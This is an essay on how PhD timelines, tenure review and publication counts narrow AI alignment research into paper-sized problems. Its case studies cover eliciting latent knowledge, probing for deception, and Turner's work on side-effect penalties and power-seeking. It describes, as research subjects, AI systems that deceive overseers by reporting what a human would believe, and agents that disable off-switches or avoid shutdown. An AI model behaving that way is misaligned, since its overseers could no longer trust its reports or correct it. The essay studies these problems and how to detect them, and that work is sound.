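# PhD deadlines, publication counts and the least publishable unit in alignment research

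## Alignment questions, papers and academic careers

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Companies, nonprofit institutes and universities all do it. At universities, doctoral students and junior professors do much of the work. They hold their posts for fixed terms, and senior academics judge them largely on the papers they publish. Some people suspect that these conditions push researchers toward problems that fit into one paper, whether or not those problems matter most. Most studies of how career rules change research concern other sciences, and the evidence for alignment is mainly testimony from people in the field.

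### A large alignment question

One central question in alignment research is how to tell whether an AI system reports what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. Later papers still start from the version of this question in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

Their example is a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for the owner to operate. The owner trains a model, the predictor, which takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they rate well. But a video may show a safe diamond because the actions replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. If so, the predictor must have represented the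 tampering somewhere in its internal computation, since otherwise it could hardly have predicted the video correctly. That information is "latent" in the sense that the model uses it but the people watching the screen never see it.

An obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions about scenes simple enough that people are sure of the right answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both get full marks in this training. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's own picture of the scene into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. Their answers are identical on easy scenes, so the training data cannot separate them. On a scene with invisible tampering, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is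 safe. If the people who label the training scenes make mistakes, the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supports adding more cameras but not relying on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor at once.

In December 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Four and a half years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) partly explained the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They proved that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem leaves open that such training often works, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the model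 and favour one kind of internal process over another. There is some reason to think that looking inside could help. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which presents a new training method, cites earlier findings that signals in a model's hidden states can predict whether a statement is true even when the model's text is misleading. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a design for an honest predictor but states that the design does not fully resolve the question.

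A question of this size is too big for one paper, so researchers work on parts of it or on proxy problems. A *proxy problem* is an easier problem that researchers work on in place of the intended one because they believe solving it will help with the intended one. Christiano and colleagues openly worked on a proxy problem by assuming that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net (a network of variables with arrows showing which depends on which), although they expected any real model to be much messier. They thought a method that worked in all the simple cases they could think of would be a useful first step, to be followed by work on messier systems and experiments.

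A *paper-sized problem* is one that researchers can state, test and get accepted for publication on its own, usually within about a year. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues roughly fits this description. They formally define the question, prove a result about one class of methods, and end their introduction by hoping that empirical researchers will follow up with solutions. Paper-sized problems overlap with proxy problems but are not the same. A paper-sized problem can be part of the intended question, as it is here, while a proxy problem can occupy a research group for a decade.

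### What a machine learning paper is

Machine learning researchers publish mainly in short, peer-reviewed papers at annual conferences, of which NeurIPS is one of the largest. Its *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) limits a submission to nine pages of content, including figures and tables. Proofs and experimental details can go in appendices that don't count toward the limit, but reviewers need not read supplementary material. Reviewers aren't told the authors' names. They score each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. NeurIPS set the 2026 submission deadline for May 6 and decisions for September 24, so a single attempt at publication takes about four and a half months on top of the research.

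Within those nine pages, a typical paper makes a claim, supports it with an experiment or a proof, and compares the result with earlier work. Thin testing is a recognised weakness, and NeurIPS uses "limited evaluation" as its example of a reason to reject when describing each of the two borderline scores. This is awkward for a question like the one about the diamond, where nobody can check the answer in the most interesting cases.

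The NeurIPS organisers seem aware of what the conference-paper format leaves out. In *A choice of contribution types*, NeurIPS (2026) announced a category called "Concept & Feasibility" for highly novel ideas that are too broad for a single paper to validate. One of its model examples is a 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new kind of neural network. The paper reported promising results on a family of simple image tasks and explicitly did not try to explore everything the design could do. The organisers warn that the bar for this category is high and expect most submissions to use the "General" type instead. They also ask area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, to encourage risk and to accept that new approaches cannot match the best existing results at first. These rules show what the organisers want but are weak evidence of what reviewers do. Christiano and colleagues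 avoided conference review altogether by releasing their work as a long online document.

Author order also carries information. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the supervisor. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Pei, Yang and Wu, 2025) tested this convention using LaTeX, a typesetting system in which authors can define their own shorthand commands. Scientists reuse these commands from one manuscript to the next, so the commands can help identify who worked on a paper's text. Across 76,749 computer science papers, first authors' commands appeared most, and contributions tended to decrease down the author list. In economics, where authors are usually listed alphabetically, contributions were fairly even.

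In a larger sample covering many fields, Pei and colleagues also found that first authors concentrated on methods and experiments, and last authors on introductions and discussions. If alignment papers follow the same pattern, the supervisor plays a large part in defining the problem and the student does most of the work of solving it. That would complicate any explanation that assumes students choose small problems on their own. However, the method mostly tracks people who write equations, and it probably undercounts students on their first paper.

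Make4all's *Understanding gender equity in author order assignment* reports that at three leading conferences on machine learning and human-computer interaction, the most junior author was more likely to be listed first and the most senior last, but these effects disappeared or even reversed for women.

### From the doctorate to tenure

Researchers take no licensing exam. *Introduction to the Responsible Conduct of Research*, from the US government's Office of Research Integrity, points out that others judge them primarily by the quality of their research, and that a trainee's supervisor should know that trainee's research best. A doctoral student therefore depends unusually heavily on one person's opinion. A committee of professors decides whether the thesis earns the degree, but the supervisor guides the project from day to day and later writes the letter of recommendation that other universities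 read.

After the doctorate, some graduates apply directly for professorships, and others first take a temporary research post as a postdoc. Postdocs are neither students nor faculty, and they are usually paid from someone else's grant. The Office of Research Integrity describes the post as a time to develop the independence and the record that a regular appointment requires. Hiring committees of professors compare candidates by their letters, research plans and publications, and publication lists have grown over the years.

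In the United States a successful candidate usually starts as an assistant professor on the tenure track. *Tenure* is a permanent appointment that the university can end only for adequate cause, or in special circumstances such as a financial emergency. The American Association of University Professors' *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* sets out the usual terms. Probation should last at most seven years, and the university should give at least a year's notice if it does not intend to keep someone, so the decision comes in about the sixth year. This fixed probationary period, after which a junior professor gets a permanent post or must leave, is called the *tenure clock*.

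Several groups judge a tenure candidate. Under the University of Rochester's *3rd Year Reappointment, Tenure, and Promotion Guidelines*, a committee or the whole tenured faculty reviews a junior professor in the third year, and should not recommend reappointment if it seriously doubts that a tenure case will succeed within three more years. So the useful time for showing results is shorter than the full tenure clock. The computing school at William & Mary, in Virginia, normally holds its tenure review in the sixth year and considers research, teaching and service. A candidate who fails can appeal in the same year, after which the decision is final. Most leave after one more year. Under the University of Memphis' *Department Policies and Procedures*, a department committee deliberates without the department chair, the chair adds a separate recommendation, and both go to the dean. Tenure reviews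 also commonly draw on letters from professors at other universities.

The AAUP lists freedom of teaching and research among the purposes of tenure and holds that professors on probation should have the same academic freedom as other faculty. In principle, an assistant professor may therefore spend six years on the diamond problem and publish nothing, and any pressure to do otherwise comes through the reviews.

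### Three claims about publication pressure

Complaints about publication pressure tend to combine three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that researchers split finished results into more papers, that they choose smaller problems from the start, and that they come to believe an answer to the small problem also answers the large one. Suppose a doctoral student trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden states, and finds that it can pick out false statements on three kinds of question. The student might publish three papers, one for each kind of question. Or the student might have chosen the project because those questions have known answers, while thinking that the important cases are the ones without. Or the student might conclude that the probe finds what information a model holds in general, including where no overseer could check.

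Splitting results across papers is the best documented of the three, at least as a recognised practice. *Salami slicing* means dividing one study or body of results into several papers to raise the number of publications. The *least publishable unit* is the smallest amount of new content that reviewers will accept as a paper. The Office of Research Integrity, in a definition that the University of Hong Kong quotes for its researchers, adds that slicing can make a finding look better supported than it is, because more studies appear to back it. In *Avoiding plagiarism, self-plagiarism, and other questionable writing practices*, Roig repeats a case from two former editors of a medical journal, in which researchers sent that journal the results on the mothers from a trial at a birthing centre and sent the results on the infants to another journal.

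Florida State University's *The Pressure to Publish* finds nothing wrong with dividing a large project into several papers if the project divides naturally and the papers refer to one another. NeurIPS uses the term "thin slicing" for a related tactic, submitting two or more very similar papers in the hope that one gets in, and it may reject them.

FORRT's *Salami slicing*, a glossary entry from a group that promotes open research training, notes that a split like this often comes after the study is over. Comparing papers by the same people to see whether they share data, methods and hypotheses can establish that the researchers cut up their results. But because the research was already complete when they split it, the comparison can't show whether they would have studied something else under different rules.

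Choosing a smaller problem from the start is much harder to detect. It breaks no rule, each resulting paper may be complete and sound, and the larger project that the researcher decided against produces no paper. A long list of modest papers doesn't show that someone has done this, because a researcher working through a large problem in stages would produce the same list. Better evidence would come from what researchers considered and dropped, or from comparing the choices of similar people on short and long contracts, or of the same people before and after tenure. Even then, a small problem may have been the sensible choice, because nobody yet knows how to start on some large questions.

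The claim about belief concerns what researchers think a result means, so publication counts and career data cannot test it directly. A direct test would compare what a paper tested with what its authors conclude, and check whether they and the people who cite them treat the easier case as an answer to the harder one. The works on latent knowledge described above are mostly counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues call success in simple cases a first step, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* lists the question as open despite its own proposal. But these few careful works on one question don't show how common the confusion is elsewhere. Printed caveats are also imperfect evidence of belief, because NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations. Authors therefore have a reason to include a caveat whether or not it affects what they work on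 next.

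## How an alignment question is cut down to the size of a paper

Researchers who settle for a smaller problem rarely leave a record of the larger one, but Alex Turner did. During a doctorate in computer science at Oregon State University from 2016 to 2022, Turner wrote down the large question and published papers on smaller ones. He later said publicly that some of those papers had helped little. A similar record exists for the question about the diamond in the vault, although several research groups narrowed that one.

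### A penalty for damage nobody specified

In the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) asked a large question, whether people can build smart AI agents that have limited impact on the world and don't seek power on their own, even if nobody has fully solved alignment. Turner thought it about 70% likely that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course.

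The research began with a more modest problem. An engineer can reward a robot for crossing a room but cannot list everything it should leave alone on the way. In Turner's example, the robot kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalise that.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) turned this into a mathematical problem. They assumed that designers will sometimes give an agent the wrong reward function, notice, and correct it. On this view, damage matters because it can leave the agent unable to do well on the corrected reward. The agent cannot protect that ability directly, because the designers don't yet know what the corrected reward will be. But a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. They therefore hoped that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue a batch of random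 goals will usually keep its ability to pursue the right one. They called the method *attainable utility preservation* (AUP).

They worked with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards as it goes. The designer supplies the main reward function R and some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each auxiliary function, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward available to an agent that takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible for that function, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then trains on an adjusted reward:

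Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Adjusted reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's prospects on the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the scale makes it a proportion, and the designer picks λ to set how cautious the agent should be. If reaching the target earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the agent can pursue no auxiliary goal afterwards, so the penalty equals the whole scale and the adjusted reward is 1 − λ. The agent still gains 0.33 by reaching the target at the default λ of 0.67, but it never reaches the target if λ is above 1.

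The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because the designers want to discourage the agent from dodging a shutdown, which would leave it better able to pursue its goals than doing nothing would. The penalty is measured against doing nothing at the current step. Comparing with the world as it was at the start would penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the comparison were with a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect its reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken without the agent's help.

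Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, tiny grids of square cells, with episodes of at most 20 steps. Each contained one possible side effect, and an agent that caused it received a hidden penalty of −2. They compared several versions of AUP with an ordinary learning agent and with relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for losing access to states of the world.

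| What the agent should avoid | AUP with a perfect model of the world | AUP without a model | Relative reachability | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Disabling its off-switch | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
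| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The only version that passed all five tests could predict the world perfectly nine steps ahead. The version without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step at a time, and the benefit of disabling the switch arrives later. Turner and colleagues had designed the off-switch test, and they expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their choices of comparison and penalty. The table is therefore better evidence for those design choices than for random goals. The more surprising finding was that five random auxiliary goals were enough in the crate world. If the ability to pursue one goal had little to do with the ability to pursue another, Turner and colleagues would have needed an enormous number of goals before one happened to protect the crate.

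### A larger game and a score made of green cells

These worlds had a few dozen states each, and an obvious objection was that the method might fail in larger ones. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, provided a harder test. SafeLife is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so one disturbance can spread far. Wainwright and Eckersley offered it as a way to measure progress on side effects, not as a direct path to a general solution.

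Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones, and nothing for the green cells in its way. The side-effect score measured how far the final green pattern differed from the one that would have formed without the agent. SafeLife has billions of possible states, so the gridworld method of using random goals would have needed far too much data. The researchers instead trained a small neural network to compress each screen into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward.

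The researchers compared AUP with PPO, a standard training algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. In the easiest building task, AUP caused 28% of PPO's side effects after five million steps and matched or beat it on reward. With more green cells on the board, it caused 63% of PPO's side effects and earned less reward. In the red-cell task, it still caused about three quarters of PPO's side effects. It arguably did best in the one task with randomly appearing cells, where it earned 111% of PPO's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. The researchers had tuned their settings only on the easiest building task, and in the main comparison they tested agents on the same levels used for training. But a further experiment on the easiest task included an endless supply of new levels, and even the worst version of AUP in that experiment caused fewer side effects than PPO.

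A much cruder rule, which penalised the agent for any cell that differed from its starting value, led to less damage than AUP in two of the four tasks, though it earned less reward. It did well in static levels because it was almost a direct penalty on the damage score, but it was nearly useless once cells began appearing at random.

Turner and colleagues also defined the agent's true objective to include people's preferences about the green cells, so a low score counted as success by definition. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but the original difficulty was that nobody can write down what the agent should leave alone. They could not fully explain why the method worked, either. More auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one goal did well and more than two did poorly.

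### From side effects to theorems about power

AUP depends on different goals requiring similar means, so that an agent that loses the means to one usually loses the means to others. Turner then asked which features of an environment make this true. This question connected side effects to *instrumental convergence*, a much older worry in alignment research that agents with very different aims would all pursue power and resources because these help with so many goals.

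Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onward. The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent didn't choose where it started. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the factor in front turns the total into something like an average per step. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets that state's reward at each step, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can either stay or move once to a second state and remain there can pick the better of the two rewards, which is 2/3 on average.

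The theorems are about "most" reward functions, meaning most of the ways to shuffle any given reward function's values among the states. In a simplified Pac-Man, the game can end with the player caught by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Values of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Being caught has the top value in two of them, and a fruit has it in four. Whatever the starting values, at least as many shuffles favour survival as favour death, because there are more ways to survive. The main theorem extends this counting to sets of long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of another, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run tends to end up in the larger set. Designers usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so such agents tend to avoid it.

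The proof assumes that the world is finite, that the agent can observe all of it, and that the agent finds the best possible strategy. It also gives every shuffle equal weight, although designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned strategies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also did not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it away from others. This gap is serious because the worry was about people losing control, and an agent can raise its power in this sense even in a world with nobody else in it.

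*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced the assumption that the agent acts optimally with a condition called *retargetability*. A decision procedure is retargetable if, for every setting that makes it choose an outcome from set A, one can shuffle that setting in n distinct ways that each make it choose an outcome from set B. At least n times as many settings then lead to B as to A. Procedures that choose at random meet the condition, as do many that learn, but a procedure that always picks the same outcome doesn't.

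Turner and Tadepalli illustrated this with Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game in which rewards are rare. DQN, a learning algorithm, never got out of the first room, so changing the rewards could not redirect it to the rest of the level. An algorithm that explores well can be redirected, and most settings of its rewards would favour leaving the room, because far more outcomes lie outside. They inferred that more capable training methods will produce stronger tendencies to seek power. They labelled the extension to real systems as speculation. It requires that different rewards in training give an agent different internal goals.

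Critics have focused on this kind of step. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examined how these and similar theorems bear on existential risk from AI, and has since concluded that they do not establish the version of instrumental convergence that the argument for catastrophe requires.

### What Turner concluded, and who disagreed

Turner had doubts about the approach before finishing, and said in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that it didn't engage with *inner alignment*, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. AUP adjusts the reward, so it can only help if the reward shapes the agent's aims as intended.

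In 2022, after completing the dissertation, Turner called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", meaning the alignment of AI that can do most of what people can. Turner was still delighted that preserving a single random objective had produced cautious behaviour in complicated environments, and proud of the theorems, but regretted not leaving both topics much earlier.

Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher behind relative reachability, replied in the comments. She agreed that measures of impact were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion, and had stopped working on them too. But she thought the work on power-seeking was useful, because other researchers might build on the definitions to design systems without incentives to seek power. She also thought a formal conference paper persuades machine learning researchers more easily than the earlier informal essays, and she had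 often sent colleagues to this one. Turner answered that it was hard to imagine anyone looking back and concluding that alignment would have gone unsolved without the theorems.

They were partly using different standards. Few papers in any field could meet Turner's, whereas being a good reference was enough to meet Krakovna's. But Turner later became more critical of the theorems themselves, and by 2024 was describing the two papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and blaming thousands of misdirected hours on the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise their reward. In Turner's newer view, reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and it need not become the network's goal. If that is right, counting reward functions is little help in predicting which goals training will produce. Turner also conceded to an earlier critic that studying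 optimal strategies had been misguided from the start. Meanwhile, AI models were learning from language, whereas Turner had expected them to learn mainly from competition in simulated games.

Turner's verdict on AUP may have been a little too harsh. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the same penalty to supervising AI systems, a setting the gridworld experiments did not cover. It allows other scoring functions to replace the Q-values and adds a statistical procedure that adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That guarantee is least reassuring when a single bad outcome would be a catastrophe, which is the case Turner started from.

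### From the diamond to a probe

A year after the Alignment Research Center posed the question about the diamond, Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues published a well-known experiment on a related question in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They asked whether a method could identify what a language model represents as true from its hidden states alone, without being given any correct answers.

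Their method, *contrast-consistent search* or CCS, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Run both versions through the model and record its hidden states. Then subtract the average of all the "yes" states from each "yes" state, and do the same for "no", so that the answer word itself no longer gives the two apart. Finally, train a probe, here a simple linear classifier, that gives each version a probability p of being true. Writing x⁺ for the "yes" version and x⁻ for the "no" version, the probe minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all questions:

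Consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

Confidence = [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The consistency term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalizes that. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Neither term uses the correct answers, so the probe can separate the statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues therefore scored it by whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

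Across six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and simple inferences, CCS averaged roughly 71% accuracy, compared with 67% for asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted a model to give wrong answers. This was encouraging, because a method that only detected what the model was about to write should have failed in that test.

But people already knew the answers to all these questions. Christiano and colleagues' "human simulator" and an honest reporter would agree on a film review that any reader can classify, so high accuracy can't distinguish them. Burns and colleagues trained without human labels, as the original question called for, but they tested on questions people could answer because otherwise they would have had no accuracy to report.

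In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more basic problem. A probe can score perfectly on both terms by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words. It only has to output 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities then always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

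The proof concerns only what the loss permits. A linear probe can't represent every property, and training might still tend to find the truth, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "banana" to some film-review prompts and "shed" to the others, and the probe often sorted the prompts by that word instead of by whether the review was positive. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probe tended to pick up her opinion. This looks rather like a miniature human simulator. They concluded that methods of this kind find whichever feature is most prominent, which may or may not be what the model knows.

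Most later work went back to using labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes on prompts without "Bob" and tested whether the probes still found the right answer on prompts with it. Their best method recovered 89% of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than any in the probe's training. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 95 to 99% of a model's deceptive answers with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat, but they judged this insufficient for a robust defence.

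As of 2026, probing is a promising way to monitor models on questions where people can label some examples. But nobody has shown that probes still track the knowledge encoded in a model when no person could label the examples.

### How the questions shrank

The experiments in both cases went through much the same steps.

| | Unspecified damage | Latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The intended question | How to stop a very capable agent doing harm that nobody thought to forbid | How to learn what a very capable model knows when nobody can check |
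| Small setting | Gridworlds, then SafeLife | Yes-or-no questions from existing datasets |
| Measurable stand-in | A hidden mark for one side effect, then changes to green cells | Agreement with known answers |
| Baseline | An ordinary agent without a penalty | Asking the model directly |
| Condition dropped | An agent able to find ways around the penalty | Questions that people can't answer |

The small setting lets researchers repeat an experiment many times. One SafeLife run with AUP took about eight hours on a graphics processor, and the main comparison alone needed dozens of runs. The stand-in lets a program do the scoring. The baseline gives reviewers a comparison they can assess, but researchers have some freedom in choosing it, and AUP looks better compared with PPO than with the crude rule about changed cells.

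The condition that researchers drop to fit a question into a paper tends to be the one that made it an alignment question. It is hard to study an agent that can outwit its designers, or a fact that no human can verify, in a nine-page paper with a results table.

None of this shows that career incentives caused the narrowing. Turner attributes part of it to a preference for comfortable problems with clear boundaries, but anyone who wants to run an experiment has to narrow the question too. Christiano and colleagues, at a nonprofit with no thesis committee, made a drastic simplifying assumption about how the predictor reasons. Farquhar and colleagues, at a company, ran an experiment that added random words such as "banana" to prompts.

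### Decomposition or substitution

Decomposition is a sound way to simplify a question because the answer to the small problem would form part of an answer to the large one. Simplification becomes substitution when the small problem replaces the large one, and solving it perfectly would leave the large one almost no closer to being solved. Researchers can check for this by imagining the small problem completely solved, then asking what would still be missing and whether the solution would keep working once they restored the condition they had dropped.

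SafeLife does not do very well on this test. Even if an agent never disturbed a green cell, the results would not show whether AUP would still work on an agent clever enough to get round the penalty. The move from gridworlds to SafeLife did add some of what the gridworlds had left out, in the form of size and randomness. Those were the conditions a reviewer would ask about first, but probably not the ones that mattered most for the dissertation's question.

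The theorems are harder to classify as a decomposition or a substitution. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the conclusion holds without the assumption of optimal behaviour, which critics could fairly object to, and this is how decomposition ought to proceed. They left open the link between rewards in training and the goals a system ends up with. The theorems are a real part of the answer if future systems will choose actions by their expected outcomes, but if Turner's later view of training is right, they apply to a different kind of machine. Researchers still disagree about this, so the classification is partly an open empirical question.

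Mallen and colleagues give an example of restoring a dropped condition. They could not test questions beyond all human knowledge, so they tested questions harder than those used to train the probe. The fall from 89% to 75% gives some idea of how the method weakens as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grows, and another group could test a larger gap.

Small settings are much better for exposing bad methods than for vindicating good ones. Researchers don't need a superhuman model to see that a probe which sorts film reviews by the word "banana" can't be relied on to report what a model knows. Christiano and colleagues deliberately used simple cases this way. They looked for a situation in which each proposal would fail, and they treated a single plausible failure as a reason to change the proposal. A success in a small setting needs a further argument for why it should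 carry over to larger ones, and writing that argument is usually much harder than running the experiment.

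## How many papers are expected, and why publication lists have grown

Researchers have to narrow a question before they can run an experiment, and a researcher who needs ten papers has to do this ten times. It is hard to say how many papers a machine learning researcher needs, because universities' written rules tend not to give a number and most of the numbers people repeat come from custom and advice.

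### Admission, graduation and hiring

Stanford's *PhD Admissions* gives a typical grade average for applicants of at least 3.6 on a 4-point scale. It sets no minimum number of papers, although applicants must list every publication. NYU's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes research experience among the most important criteria, along with grades, letters and an essay, but also gives no number of papers. *How Applications are Evaluated*, a guide for applicants by professors at the University of Michigan and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, explains that Michigan reviewers score each application from 1 to 6 on academic record, letters, experience and statements, and then overall. Publications have no separate score. But there are many more good applicants than places, and a professor with money for one student may have to compare several strong ones. The guide's example is a choice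 between an applicant who has published a study and one who has taught a great deal but never submitted any research.

People who advise applicants say openly that a paper helps. Might's *HOWTO* tells would-be students of science and computing that they can get in without a publication but that it is "just harder". The Computing Research Association's *The Graduate School Application Form* advises undergraduates with unpublished results to push their collaborators to submit them. In a guide to doctoral applications in deep learning, Dettmers (2018) assumed that readers aiming for top programmes had probably already published at least once. Competition has probably grown in the eight years since.

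None of this advice includes figures on how many admitted students had published, and applicants may overestimate what they need, as they seem to in astronomy. In a survey by a task force of the American Astronomical Society, 83% of doctoral programmes said that most of the students they admitted had no refereed paper (AAS, 2025). Of the applicants it surveyed, 93% had been admitted somewhere, though only 27% had a first-author paper. Yet the task force found a growing belief that a first-author paper is required. Machine learning may well be stricter, since an undergraduate can finish a project in it fairly quickly. But undergraduates who wrongly believe they need a paper would be pushed toward quick projects just as much as if they were right.

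Whether a thesis committee also expects papers at leading conferences seems to depend on the supervisor and the department. PulseAugur's *ML PhD Graduation Debate* summarises a Reddit argument about whether a hypothetical student should graduate with four years of solid work, a coherent thesis and three first-author papers at good venues, but none at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the most prestigious machine learning conferences. The disagreement suggests there is no settled rule, but an online argument about a hypothetical student is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how often committees hold students back.

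The best recent number for faculty hiring comes from software engineering, a neighbouring field. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) repeats the claim that a new PhD needs "10 good papers" to get a good academic interview, and adds that jobs in industry are similar. Fortune (2026) reports that hiring and tenure in AI often depend on accumulating peer-reviewed papers, but gives no number. Ten is a rough guide at best, because it is a common belief in one part of computing and nobody derived it from the records of people who got jobs.

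Candidates also have longer to build a record than they used to. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) report in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* that the share of new assistant professors in computing who had completed a postdoc rose from 15% in 2018 to 33% in 2024, while the share who came straight from a PhD fell from 38% to 30%. They attribute this partly to tight budgets, which left fewer faculty posts, and partly to fellowship programmes that paid for postdocs in the meantime. A postdoc usually means more years in which to publish, so some of the growth in candidates' publication lists may reflect only the extra time.

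A feedback loop could also keep raising the expected number of papers, even if no committee believed that more papers make a better scientist. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* describes a loop in which employers use publication counts to select applicants, so applicants submit more papers. Professors then have more papers to review and less time to judge the quality of anyone's work, so they rely more on counts. Zorn, Conte and colleagues (2020) had described parts of the same loop in *Evolving Methods for Evaluating and Disseminating Computing Research*, after interviewing leading academics. They reported rising pressure on authors to produce, and greater consequences for a career each time a major conference accepts or rejects a paper. CHI, a conference on how people use computers, had needed 3,072 reviewers that year for 3,126 submissions.

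### The advice to judge a few papers

Proposals to reduce the pressure to publish in quantity are older than modern machine learning. In *Opting Out of the Numbers Game*, Garfield blamed this pressure for the habit of slicing projects into their least publishable units. He favoured limiting how many works a committee may consider, as Marcia Angell of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and DeWitt Stetten of the US National Institutes of Health had each proposed.

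The Computing Research Association, whose members include nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, adopted a version of this in 2015. According to that March's announcement, *Best Practices in Evaluating Scholarship in Hiring, Tenure, and Promotion* (Wright, 2015), Batya Friedman and Fred Schneider wrote a memo for the association after a committee spent 18 months on the question and interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industrial units. *CRA Best Practice Memos* recommends that hiring committees judge candidates on their top one or two publications, and tenure committees on the most important three to five, which can include software and other artifacts. Reviews in the first years of a post should allow for the fact that good research takes two or three years and its impact takes longer to appear.

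This would let a doctoral student spend three years on one hard alignment question and publish one very good paper without being worse off at the hiring stage than a rival with ten papers.

There is little sign that committees took the advice. Amato and colleagues, writing for the same association ten years later, reported that publication volume had risen despite it. They also reported that reviewers relied more on paper counts because they can't read and assess everything a candidate has written. They thought the counting might be contributing to abuses such as predatory journals and the publication of incremental results, and they repeated the advice to put quality first. This evidence is indirect, because some departments may have followed the memo closely while the field as a whole moved toward more papers and more counting. Nobody seems to have surveyed departments to find out.

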